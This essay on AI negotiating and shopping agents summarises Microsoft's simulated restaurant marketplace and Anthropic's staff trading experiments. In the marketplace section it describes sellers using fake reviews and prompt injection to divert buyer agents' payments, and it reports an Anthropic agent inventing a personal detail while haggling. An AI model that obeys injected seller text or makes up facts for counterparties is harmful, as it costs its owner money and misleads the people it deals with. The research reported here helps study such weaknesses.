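Negotiating agents are probably most attractive for small contracts. Suppose a negotiator costs $400 a day, and a day of haggling would cut 2% from an $8,000 order for brackets. That saves $160, so a sensible purchasing department accepts the quoted price. If software can do the same work for $10, negotiating becomes worthwhile, in line with the Coasean argument about transaction costs.

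But a lower price by itself only moves $160 from the bracket workshop to the buyer. For both sides to gain, they have to find terms that are worth more to one than they cost the other. The workshop might be short of cash and value being paid fifty days sooner at $250. If paying early costs the buyer $60, they can agree on early payment in return for the 2% discount. The buyer then gains $100 and the workshop $90.

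PYMNTS gives no figures for savings or the number of contracts, so there is no way to tell how much of the benefit comes from better terms and how much from pressing suppliers on price. The difference matters for growth because only better terms increase the two companies' combined gains. It also matters to a small supplier whose owner answers messages in the evening, while the buyer's software can negotiate all night.

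### Agents on both sides

If the workshop had an agent too, this would become an agent-to-agent transaction. By December 2026 the best-known companies had put surprisingly little of this into use. OpenAI's dots, for example, could not talk to one another. Samir Ahmed, who leads technical work on dots, said on 1 December that the company wanted this but wasn't actively working on it (Exame, *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?*, 2026). The next day OpenAI opened dots to its cheaper Plus subscription, so many more people could have one, but the dots still couldn't deal with each other.

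In October Meta previewed a Personal Agent Protocol for linking personal agents with businesses, which it was still developing with the software company Sierra and other partners. Muse could use the protocol to ask a shop's agent about the terms for returning a lamp, instead of having to interpret a help page, as it does now.

The food distributor Gordon Food Service and its supplier Tyson Foods have gone further, in a pilot that uses Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which gives agents from different companies a common way to describe what they can do, hand over tasks and follow the replies. The two firms' agents exchanged information to find products and track sales, while each firm kept its internal data and tools separate. That could save staff a lot of emails, but Exame's account describes no bargaining over price, and it comes from a case study by Google Cloud, which has an interest in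 the protocol's success. More than 150 organisations supported Agent2Agent by April 2026, but that doesn't show that they let agents use it to sign contracts, which is a much harder step.

*How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), by the consulting firm Cognizant, describes a demonstration in which a traveller's agent bargains with the agent of an invented hotel, the Seabreeze Inn. The developers used an "arbiter", a program with fixed rules, for the binding part of the negotiation, because a language model might reveal its owner's limit or concede more than it should. The buyer's side sets out what it is authorised to accept, the hotel submits a sealed bid, and the arbiter determines whether a deal is possible. The traveller must then approve the deal before any money moves.

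The arbiter resembles the sealed-price rule from the Myerson and Satterthwaite example. It can stop an agent from revealing that its owner would pay $180 for the room, but the traveller still has a reason to enter $150 if that might be enough, so some worthwhile bookings would presumably still fail. The same design could be useful for the desk or the brackets, but so far it is only a demonstration with a fictional hotel.

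### How much agents buy

Agents' purchases are still small in total. Mastercard's management said on its third-quarter call that they were increasing week on week but that the numbers were not yet significant overall. The research firm eMarketer expects agents to handle $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026, Digiday reports. That is about two days of sales at Amazon's online stores, which took $68.5 billion in the third quarter, though Amazon's figure includes sales outside the US.

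$1.44 billion is about 0.005% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. That share overstates what these purchases could have added to output, since most people who bought something through an agent would have bought something similar anyway. The purchases are too small to have had a visible effect on growth. They are a poor guide to how large the effect could become, because the products are new and the most prominent wallet opened to a limited group only in November.

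AI already influences what people look at more than how they pay. The consulting firm Bain found that roughly one in four online shoppers planned to start their holiday shopping on an AI platform. According to Adobe, people who reached US shopping sites from AI tools in September were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors. In August 2025 they had been 9% less likely. Some of the difference may reflect who uses AI tools, since people who have already compared products are likely to be close to buying.

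Shoppers are more reluctant to let agents complete purchases on their own. In a survey by Okta, which sells identity and access software, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed. Another 67% said they were unlikely to, including 41% who wouldn't do it at all. Among early adopters, 62% were willing. These answers are about a hypothetical purchase, and people may become more willing after an agent has made a few correct purchases for them, or much less willing after one mistake.

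Businesses aren't fully ready either. In a Gartner survey of senior marketing leaders, 61% had adapted their content to make it easier for machines to interpret, but only 30% had designed an interface or process for agents to buy through. It's hard to know how much of the low volume comes from cautious shoppers and how much from shops that block agents or haven't prepared for them. Better protocols would help with the shops but wouldn't do much for shoppers who want to see a product before paying for it.

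The negotiating software at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone may already handle larger sums than all the shopping agents combined, because corporate contracts are large and the software was in use months before ChatGPT Wallet. This is a guess, since there are no published figures.

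## Microsoft's simulated marketplace: finding a good match among many agents

Deals between agents are still rare outside pilots, so studying a whole market of them requires a simulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order food or home repairs from businesses' agents. The case for faster growth assumes that an agent able to question many sellers at almost no cost will find its principal a better match. In the simulation, the quality of the match depended heavily on which sellers the agent saw and which of them answered first.

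### One order from start to finish

The full market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and contractors in the other. All the customers and businesses are fictional.

One customer, Alice Babel, wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent receives that request and the dish's average price, say $11, with instructions to meet every requirement as cheaply as possible. It has no information about which restaurants have live music or what they charge. A restaurant's agent has its own menu, prices and amenities, but it learns what Alice wants only if her agent contacts it.

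Alice's agent writes a search query, and the marketplace returns the names and descriptions of restaurants whose menus match, ten to a page. Her agent asks some of them questions, and a restaurant's agent can reply with text or with a formal proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. Alice's agent then pays for one of the proposals or keeps looking.

Suppose three restaurants send proposals. The first offers the flautas for $9 and has live music but no outdoor seating. The second has both and charges $12, and the third has both and charges $10. Bansal and colleagues score a purchase as

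*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price and *V* is what the customer would gain from having the whole request met, which they set at twice the average price, so $22 for Alice. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity and 0 if anything is missing. The third restaurant gives Alice 22 − 10 = $12 and the second gives her $10. The first gives her −$9, because without outdoor seating the meal counts for nothing and she has still paid for it.

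Under this formula, a bad match lowers the score far more than a high price does. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all purchases. The highest possible total in the restaurant market was about $2,200, or $22 per customer, since many customers wanted more than one dish.

### Close to the best possible deals, given a good short list

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules. One picks at random among restaurants that serve the right dishes, and another picks the cheapest of them. A third picks at random among restaurants that have both the right dishes and the requested amenities, so its choice always meets the request but ignores the price.

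When agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models beat the first two rules. These models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. By asking questions, the agents had evidently learned things they couldn't have learned from a menu.

The agents did much better when the researchers replaced the search with an ideal one that gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came very close to the optimum and beat even the third rule, so they must have found lower prices as well as good matches. Microsoft's accompanying blog post, *Magentic Marketplace*, gives a slightly different list of near-optimal models, with GPT-5 and the two Claude models alongside GPT-4.1.

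Smaller open models, which anyone can run, varied in performance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b outperformed GPT-4o in the restaurant market. Alibaba's Qwen3-14b did badly even with ideal search. Some Qwen agents stopped before paying, and others bought far too much.

The ideal search does much of the matching by cutting 300 businesses to three before the agent sends a message. In a real market, whoever runs the platform would do this filtering.

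### Longer lists, worse choices

Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100 while keeping the market at 100 customers and 300 restaurants, and welfare fell for every model they tried. More results should not harm a competent shopper, who can always ignore the extra ones.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | −6% |
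| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | −8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | −21% |
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 | −45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | −67% |

These are approximate totals from Microsoft's post. The text gives GPT-5's final figure as $1,400, but the chart shows about $1,100, which fits the 44% fall that Bansal and colleagues report. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the result probably understates what the model can do.

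Most agents contacted only a few restaurants for each customer, however many they saw. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o lost little by this, but Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted restaurants that didn't have what the customer wanted. Gemini sent more than 100 messages per customer when it had 100 results, but got worse deals than it did from a list of three.

Searching widely, which agents are supposed to be good at, didn't help here. Bansal and colleagues suspect that talking to many unsuitable restaurants fills the model's working text with irrelevant conversation and makes the first proposals to arrive more likely to be poor. Poor first proposals would matter little if agents waited for better ones, but they rarely did.

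### The first offer usually wins

In a separate test, the researchers recorded whether an agent accepted the first, second or third proposal it received. GPT-4o took the first every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% and GPT-OSS-20b 80%. GPT-4.1 accepted later proposals most often, at least when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third only 13%.

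Bansal and colleagues call this first-proposal bias, and estimate that it gives speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but its size is less certain. The published percentages are nearly all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen purchases per model in each market. Claude's 93% for the first proposal and 7% for the third would then be fourteen purchases and one. If one more purchase had gone to the third proposal instead of the first, the ratio would have fallen from 14 to 6.5.

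It's also unclear how much the quality of the proposals mattered. In a companion test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of the search results, the three businesses were identical. If their proposals were equally good too, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first. The long lists are better evidence that choosing hastily leads to worse results for customers, because the early proposals in those lists could be bad matches.

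In the companion test, the leading commercial models chose almost evenly among the three positions in the search results, so they could treat options fairly when they saw them together. To compare proposals, they would have had to wait before paying for one they already had. An agent whose task is to place an order may take the first acceptable proposal because that finishes the task. Bansal and colleagues think language models may have a deeper weakness in handling decisions that unfold over time.

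### What sellers would do about it

A seller who learns that buyers take the first offer will try to reply first. Suppose three restaurants receive the same 100 enquiries and make $3 of profit on each order, and the first to reply gets 90 orders while the others get five each. The slowest restaurant earns $15. If it cuts its price by $1 but still gets only five orders because nobody reads its late proposals, it earns $10. If it becomes the fastest, it earns $270. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $255 on a quicker agent, but it has no incentive to spend money on better food.

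Its rivals can make the same calculation, but only one restaurant can respond first. If all three spend $200 each on speed, they lose $600 in total and the diners get the same meals as before. Tomašev and colleagues expected this kind of wasteful high-frequency negotiation, though here the restaurants compete on response time rather than bargaining skill.

Prices could rise as well. A restaurant that is confident of answering first has little reason to charge Alice $10 when her agent would still record a gain at $18. It also has a reason to send a proposal before asking whether she needs outdoor seating, since asking takes time. The simulation doesn't test these effects, because the businesses in it had no chance to learn what worked. They follow from the buyers' behaviour if sellers care about profit and can observe which proposals succeed.

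### Sellers that mislead the buyer's agent

Some sellers would find it easier to manipulate the buyer's agent than to outcompete their rivals. Bansal and colleagues gave businesses descriptions with fake awards, invented customer reviews or alarming claims about competitors' hygiene. They also tried a weaker and a stronger form of prompt injection, with the stronger one presenting its instructions as an emergency.

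Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger prompt injection diverted some of Gemini's payments in the restaurant market. (A chart caption in Microsoft's post describes GPT-4.1 as considerably more vulnerable than Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with the paper.) Prompt injection worked on GPT-4o and two small models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, and often sent every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models also fell for fake awards and reviews.

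The pattern is mildly encouraging, since the tricks that work on people had little effect on the stronger models. But the descriptions were fixed in advance, and a real seller would keep trying new ones. *Toolflation* (2026) studies markets in which sellers do this round after round. The buyers are coding agents that run on the much newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they choose among software tools by reading descriptions that the sellers' agents write. The sellers' agents spontaneously began tuning those descriptions for AI readers, which distorted the market. A seller can do this without hiding instructions in the text, just by finding out which claims make a particular model more likely to choose its tool, so a filter against prompt injection would not catch it.

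### Making agents compare before they choose

The obvious remedy for first-proposal bias is to hold back the proposals until a deadline, then show them all at once. Alice's agent would see a $9 meal with no outdoor seating beside two that suit her, at $12 and $10. A seller that replied in one second would have no advantage over one that replied in sixty. Waiting a minute or two would matter little to someone buying lunch, but more to someone trying to get the last ticket to a concert.

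*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) uses a market of this type. Four merchants bid at the same time without seeing each other's offers, and the customer takes the one with the highest utility. This removes the advantage of responding quickly, but the design assumes that the customer compares offers properly, which Microsoft's agents tended not to do.

The best evidence on that step comes from hotel bookings. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among New York hotels, with all the options in one message, and repeated each choice with options swapped. Twenty-three of the models, including GPT-5.4, responded to what the hotels offered. The other five, all small open models, picked the first hotel listed in 88% to 100% of cases. Batching would therefore probably help a capable agent, but a weak one would favour the top of the list instead of the fastest seller, and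 the platform controls the list. This evidence is indirect, because the models in *PriceBench* made one-off choices and never had to wait for a message.

An agent that sees every offer may also not choose what its user would. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even after Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood, seven of the 23 models favoured all five big hotel chains over comparable independent hotels. An independent hotel could therefore lose a booking to a chain even if it answered promptly and matched the chain's price.

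*Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) examines how many sellers a buyer should negotiate with at once, and what maximum price to set for all the negotiations, when all of them must start before any has finished. Suppose each seller has a 30% chance of accepting a low price. With three sellers, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The buyer could increase this to about 88% by raising its limit until each seller has a 50% chance of accepting. Or it could keep the low price and contact six sellers, since 1 − 0.7⁶ is also about 88%. More sellers can substitute for a higher price, which is close to the original promise of easy search. However, each extra negotiation costs something to run, and on average 1.8 of the six sellers would say yes to a buyer who needs only one.

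Another approach is to train the agent to be more patient. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) does this for a selling agent. Before training, the agent focused on the buyer whose opening bid of $10.50 was slightly higher than the others, and never discovered that another buyer had a budget of $40.11. After training, it ignored the opening bids and spent three turns quoting the list price of $34.99 to every buyer to see who would raise their bid. One buyer went from $10.45 to $18.

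Several of the Magentic researchers have also tried training agents to negotiate. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that habits such as openness and eagerness to agree make a pleasant assistant but a poor representative. They trained a small model on six negotiation and scheduling tasks, one of them a marketplace. Its average score rose to 0.627, about level with GPT-4.1's 0.625 and GPT-5.2's 0.613. The improvement didn't always carry over from one task to another, though, and practice at haggling over a price may do little to teach an agent to wait when several offers are on their way. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* found that even current frontier models usually complete a negotiation but often settle for less than they could have got.

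Market rules could make patience unnecessary. Under deferred acceptance, the matching procedure described earlier, an early application has no advantage over a later, better one. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents came closer to the matches the designer intended when the rules were strategy-proof, meaning that nobody could gain by misstating their preferences. The markets were small, and some of the rules may have been too complicated for the models to follow. This remedy probably suits jobs or school places better than ordering lunch, which doesn't need a central matching round.

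### What a market of imaginary restaurants leaves out

The simulation involved no real meals, and its score assumes that a restaurant delivers exactly what its proposal lists. It also assumes that a customer's wishes fit into a few dishes and amenities, all of them essential. A real diner might give up live music for a better meal. Anthropic's experiments, in which agents traded real goods on behalf of its staff, come closer to capturing such preferences.

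The score also counts only the customer's gains and losses. If Alice overpays, the restaurant gets the extra money, but if she gets a meal she can't use, the $22 of value is lost to everyone. Only the second kind of loss matters for whether agents raise output, and the totals in the table combine the two. The steep falls probably reflect many bad matches, because overpaying alone would rarely cost a customer so much.

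All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Research in 2026 has mostly tested parts of the problem with newer models and hasn't rerun the whole market, so it's hard to say how much first-proposal bias remains. Kireyev found that models with higher scores on a general capability index chose more consistently. That is some reason to expect newer models to compare offers better, but weaker evidence that they will wait for other offers before choosing.

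The agents in the simulation also had no chance to learn from repeated dealings with the same partner. In a real market, a restaurant that lied about its outdoor seating would collect bad reviews, and Alice's agent could avoid it next time. Reviews might be quite an effective penalty for careless offers and fake awards, but they could also entrench whichever sellers were fast enough to win the first orders. *BazaarBench* (2026) allows for some of this history by having agents both buy and sell over many simulated days. Their starting stock is drawn from real eBay listings priced between $1 and $5,000. The platform records who owns each item, its condition and what the agents have promised, so researchers can trace a broken promise to the deals it affected.

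Customers in Microsoft's market hardly competed with each other, because the researchers designed the orders so that a proposal tailored to one customer wouldn't satisfy another. Real customers often want the same restaurant on the same evening. If their agents run on the same model, the agents may all rank that restaurant first, and then even one that waits and compares carefully will send its user to a full restaurant. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines this congestion in freight, where AI shippers with similar preferences pursue carriers with limited capacity. It proposes adding information about the congestion to the agents' prompts, so that some choose a different carrier.

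## Anthropic's two staff markets: agents trading real goods

In Microsoft's simulation, the researchers wrote every customer's wishes, so they always knew which restaurant was right. Real people leave things out when they describe what they want. Anthropic has run two markets in which agents traded its employees' own belongings, working from what the employees told them in a short chat.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the first market, a week of buying and selling second-hand goods at the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. The second was a book swap across six offices, and Anthropic published the results in September 2026.

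### A week of haggling without the owners

Sixty-nine employees volunteered for Project Deal. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agent's prompt. Each employee had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adding what the agent had earned from sales and subtracting what it had spent.

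The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software called on them in random order, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language, without the set proposal format used in Microsoft's market. Owners couldn't step in or approve a purchase. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world, but the setup shows what they do when they never have to wait for a person.

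One item for sale was a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs. An employee called Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent posted a request for any kind of bike and said it had up to $100 to spend. The owner's agent suggested about $75. Rowan's agent replied that this would be fair for a bike in good shape, but the tyres and the latch needed work, and offered $55. The owner's agent proposed $65, and they agreed.

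Apart from the cowboy's tears, two sensible people might have haggled in much the same way. But Rowan's agent had told the whole market its budget, which was risky because a seller who knows what a buyer can pay may ask for all of it. Another agent, shopping for a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, offered $3 and said in the same message that it could spend anything under $5. Neither seller's agent took advantage of these leaks, which are the kind that the arbiter in Cognizant's hotel demonstration is meant to prevent.

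In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listings, worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Roughly a third of the listings sold. Since every deal has two parties, the average employee took part in between five and six. At the end of the experiment, people met and handed over the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to the ping-pong balls.

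This is decent evidence that agents can run a small market for people without a special protocol, but weaker evidence for the Coasean argument that agents create trades nobody would otherwise have made. The ping-pong balls seem likely to be one such trade, but Anthropic didn't run a comparison market in which employees haggled for themselves, and the $100 gave everyone a reason to buy something.

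### Four markets and a coin toss

The employees knew they were taking part in a market, but not that Anthropic was also comparing two models. It ran the same market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and interview answers. In two markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and the employees learned which market it was only after answering a survey about all four.

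Assigning models by coin toss tends to even out differences between the employees who got Opus and those who got Haiku. If employees had chosen their own model, the keenest traders might have picked Opus, and they might also have had the nicest things to sell. They would then have made more deals whichever model they used, so comparing the two groups could have been misleading.

Differences in what people had to trade don't even out perfectly among only 69 participants, so Anthropic also compared each person's results with Opus to their own results with Haiku. About half the participants could expect to get Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. In an invented example, someone with ten attractive items might make eight deals with Opus and six with Haiku, while someone with a single old lamp might make two with Opus and none with Haiku. Both made two more deals with Opus, so the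 quality of their belongings doesn't affect the comparison. People who got the same model both times add nothing to this estimate.

### What the stronger model was worth

People made 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a big effect given the average of five or six deals per person. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance only about once in a thousand experiments.

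Most of the extra deals seem to have been purchases. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if the seller's agent used Opus, though Anthropic doesn't count this difference as statistically significant. The analysis covers 1,150 chances to sell across the two mixed markets, or a little over eight items per person in each. At 6.6 points per item, that is only about half an extra sale per person, so the other one and a half deals must have come from purchases, which benefit the owner only if they wanted the items. Opus may help more with buying because a buyer's agent has to find the right item among several hundred listings, while a seller's agent can post and wait.

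Giving everyone Opus also wouldn't necessarily lead to two more deals per person, because an Opus agent that gets to a lamp first may simply be taking a deal that a Haiku agent would have made. If the market always produced 200 deals, or 5.8 per person, whichever models people used, Opus users in a mixed market might average 6.8 and Haiku users 4.8, a gap of two. Upgrading the Haiku users to Opus would then bring everyone's average to 5.8.

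The totals weakly suggest that something like this happened. The four markets produced 782 deals, so the three that didn't count averaged 199, slightly more than the 186 in the all-Opus market that did. One of those three was also all Opus, so the comparison can't show much, but there is no obvious sign that better agents led to more trade overall. The total matters more for growth than who made the deals.

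The price results are easier to interpret because Anthropic could compare prices for the same goods. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once with an Opus seller and once with a Haiku seller, and the Opus sellers got $3.64 more on average. For example, an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65, while a Haiku agent listed the ruby at $40 and a buyer talked it down to $35.

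The folding bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller, although the owner and the buyer were the same people. This $27 gap is far larger than the average one. Language models can also respond differently to the same prompt, so two negotiations could differ a good deal by chance.

A broader estimate uses all 782 deals and draws on the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. It separates the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the seller effect was about 13% of the mean price and the buyer effect about 12%.

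If two Haiku agents would trade an item for $20, these figures imply a price of $22.68 when only the seller has Opus and $17.55 when only the buyer does. When both have it, the price is $20.23, assuming the two effects add up. Nearly all the price benefit therefore comes from having a better agent than the other side, which fits the race for better agents that Tomašev and colleagues expect.

When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents used Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than double the same-item estimate of the effect of the buyer's model, which is $2.45, most likely because the averages don't control for which goods were sold. Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things from Opus sellers.

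Anthropic acknowledges that even the same-item estimates may be too high. The coin toss decided only who had which model, not which deals took place. If an Opus buyer was better at spotting sellers who badly wanted to get rid of something, part of its $2.45 saving would come from choosing the right seller rather than from haggling. The owner would save the money either way, but the advantage might be smaller in a market with only one seller.

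Applying the percentages to larger deals would also be risky. A 12% difference would be more worrying on a $2,000 monthly rent, where it comes to $240, than on a plush toy, where it is a couple of dollars. But a landlord and a tenant have more reason to check the going rate than two colleagues trading a toy, and the experiment included nothing comparable to a lease.

### Losses that nobody seemed to notice

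Stocker and Lehr asked whether richer people would end up with the stronger AI negotiators. Project Deal suggests that this could cost everyone else money, and it also examines whether those people would notice.

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being the fairest. Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals averaged 4.06. People were about a fifth of a point more satisfied with their Opus deals on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain that difference. Anthropic calls it an uncomfortable implication that people with worse agents in a real market might not know they were losing out. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* states more bluntly in its headline that the losers "don't even notice".

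The evidence for that is weaker than the headline implies. If one end of the fairness scale meant unfair to the seller and the other meant unfair to the buyer, the average could hide some unfairness, because deals where a Haiku agent sold too cheaply could cancel out deals where one paid too much. The satisfaction result is also imprecise, since the published figures are compatible with Opus users being anywhere from about 0.3 points less satisfied to 0.7 points more satisfied.

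Participants also ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the Opus bundle for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if 60% of people prefer what a better agent gets them, a survey of this size would usually fall short of that threshold.

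The eleven people who preferred the Haiku bundle may also have been right. Paying two dollars too much for a book one wants to read is better than getting a bargain on one that one won't read. Anthropic estimated prices by comparing the same item in different markets, whereas the employees were comparing bundles of different items.

The worry is still worth taking seriously. The employees saw the results of all four markets side by side, but a real seller who gets $38 for a bicycle can't find out that another agent would have got $65, and they'll probably be pleased if $38 is more than they had hoped for. Customers usually switch from a poor product to a better one, but only if they can tell it is poor, and confidential prices would make that harder to tell.

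### Asking an agent to be tough

Telling the agent to bargain harder might be a cheaper way to get a better deal. One participant, Mark, wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Another, Brian, told his agent to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also told their agents to ask for about $26 more on average, which accounted for almost all of the difference. The remaining $1 or so could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which is also well within the range of chance.

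The agents did follow their instructions. Rowan's agent kept up its sad cowboy persona even when selling a plush toy dog, though the persona had no obvious commercial value. It seems that the agents could easily adopt a tone, but that doing so did little to change the price.

This result is less secure than the ones about the models, because participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for tough bargaining may differ from those who don't, perhaps because they own more expensive things or have stronger opinions about their value. Anthropic tried to adjust for such differences, but only assigning the instructions at random would have dealt with the ones it hadn't thought of.

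A seller's asking price is also an instruction to the agent. Participants who named higher prices got more money, though it's hard to say how much of that came from better goods. A seller who wants a good price may do better by giving the agent a number than by telling it to be ruthless. Schelling's stubborn negotiator also relies on a firm limit, and an agent can stick to one while being polite.

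Anthropic notes that its finding is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed. Perhaps a carefully thought-out strategy helps even though a general request to be aggressive doesn't. An earlier competition at MIT compared tactics across far more negotiations.

### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and negotiated deals on an open trading floor. The aim was to get everyone a summer read they would enjoy.

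This time the researchers measured how accurately the agents captured their owners' preferences. Each participant ranked ten books by interest, and Anthropic compared that ranking with the one the person's agent produced after a five-minute chat. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books.

Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agent matches its owner on a pair when it puts the same book first. Guessing would match the owner on about 22 or 23 pairs, while a 61% match rate is 27 or 28. So the chat moved the agent about a fifth of the way from guessing to knowing its owner's ranking perfectly.

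Anthropic calls this result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. That's fair, since people can't convey much about their taste in books in five minutes. But an agent with this accuracy, choosing between two of the books, would pick the wrong one nearly two times in five. These mistakes may do less harm than the error rate suggests if most of them involve books the person likes about equally, because every mistake has the same weight in that rate.

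The result is less impressive than the one Rusak, Manning and Horton got with crowd workers and small online jobs. Taste in books is probably harder to put into words. Someone may say they like history but give up on most history books after a chapter.

### Why better trading can't make up for poor knowledge

The agents traded well, but Anthropic found that the market fell short, mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their owners.

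A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reader would give one available book 10 points for enjoyment and another 4, and would give the book they brought only 2. The agent identifies the better book 61% of the time. It then gets the book it is after nine times out of ten, and otherwise the reader goes home with their old one. On average the reader gets

0.9 × (0.61 × 10 + 0.39 × 4) + 0.1 × 2 ≈ 7.1 points.

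The average would rise to 7.7 if the agent traded flawlessly but knew no more about its owner, and to 9.2 if it knew its owner perfectly but traded no better. Lack of knowledge therefore lowers the average nearly four times as much as failed trades do. Trading skill also makes an agent that misjudges what its owner wants more likely to get the wrong book.

This finding depends on the agents already being good at trading. If they got the book they were trying to get only half the time, perfect trading would add 2.8 points and perfect knowledge only 1.2. The finding may therefore not hold in markets where deals are harder to reach, such as those where both sides have good reason to hide their reservation prices.

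In Project Deal, an agent mistakenly bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which he discovered when he came to collect it. The agent had a very good idea of his taste but no information about what he already owned, presumably because nobody had thought to mention it. A ranking test like the one in Project Swap might not catch this problem, because someone can rank a snowboard or a book first and still have no use for a second copy.

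Agents can also make up details they haven't been given. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a free day with another's dog. During their long discussion, one agent apologised for replying slowly and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The outing went ahead and no harm came of it. But an agent could presumably also invent a service history for a bicycle, and the buyer would find out only after paying.

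A longer interview is the obvious solution, but it takes up the human attention that agents are supposed to save. For someone who values an hour at $25, a five-minute chat costs about $2 and a half-hour one costs $12.50. The longer chat might be worthwhile before renting a flat, but it makes little sense before buying a used paperback.

An agent could instead learn from its owner's past purchases, messages and calendar, or from many earlier trades. It could use what it learned in every later deal, so commercial agents will probably work this way. Switching agents would also become harder, as von Thun expects, because a new one would have to start again from a five-minute chat. The owner would have to trust the company behind the agent with a lot of private information, some of it valuable to sellers.

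### One agent's best deal and everyone's

The book swap was meant to get everyone a good book, which isn't the same as each agent getting the best book it can for its owner. In a hypothetical swap, Ana brings a cookbook, Ben a thriller and Carla some poetry. None of them wants to keep their own book, so each would get just 1 point from it. Ana would get 9 points from the thriller and 8 from the poetry, Ben would get 2 from the cookbook, and Carla would get 9 from the thriller.

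Ana's agent can get her favourite by swapping with Ben. That leaves Ana with 9 points, Ben with 2 and Carla with 1, a total of 12. In a three-way swap, Ana takes the poetry, Carla the thriller and Ben the cookbook, for a total of 19. Compared with the first swap, Ana loses one point and Carla gains eight. An agent that cares only about Ana would turn down the three-way swap unless Carla had something else to offer her.

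Money would solve the problem, since Carla could pay Ana to accept the poetry. Imas and Krishnan's agents had similar trouble with barter until they had money and an exchange. Without money, somebody has to decide whether Ana's agent should give up a point for Carla's sake. If all three agents come from the same company, the company could design them to make such concessions, and the group would be better off on average. But Ana might never know that her agent had passed up her favourite book, and she might reasonably feel that it was supposed to be working for her.

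### The model against the instructions, again

After the book swap, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

This is better evidence about the effect of instructions than Project Deal, because the researchers changed the instructions while keeping the owners and books the same. The instructions therefore didn't depend on what sort of person wrote them. Running each trading floor many times also reduces the effect of luck in any single negotiation. Repeated runs can't make the participants more typical, because they all use the same employees and chats.

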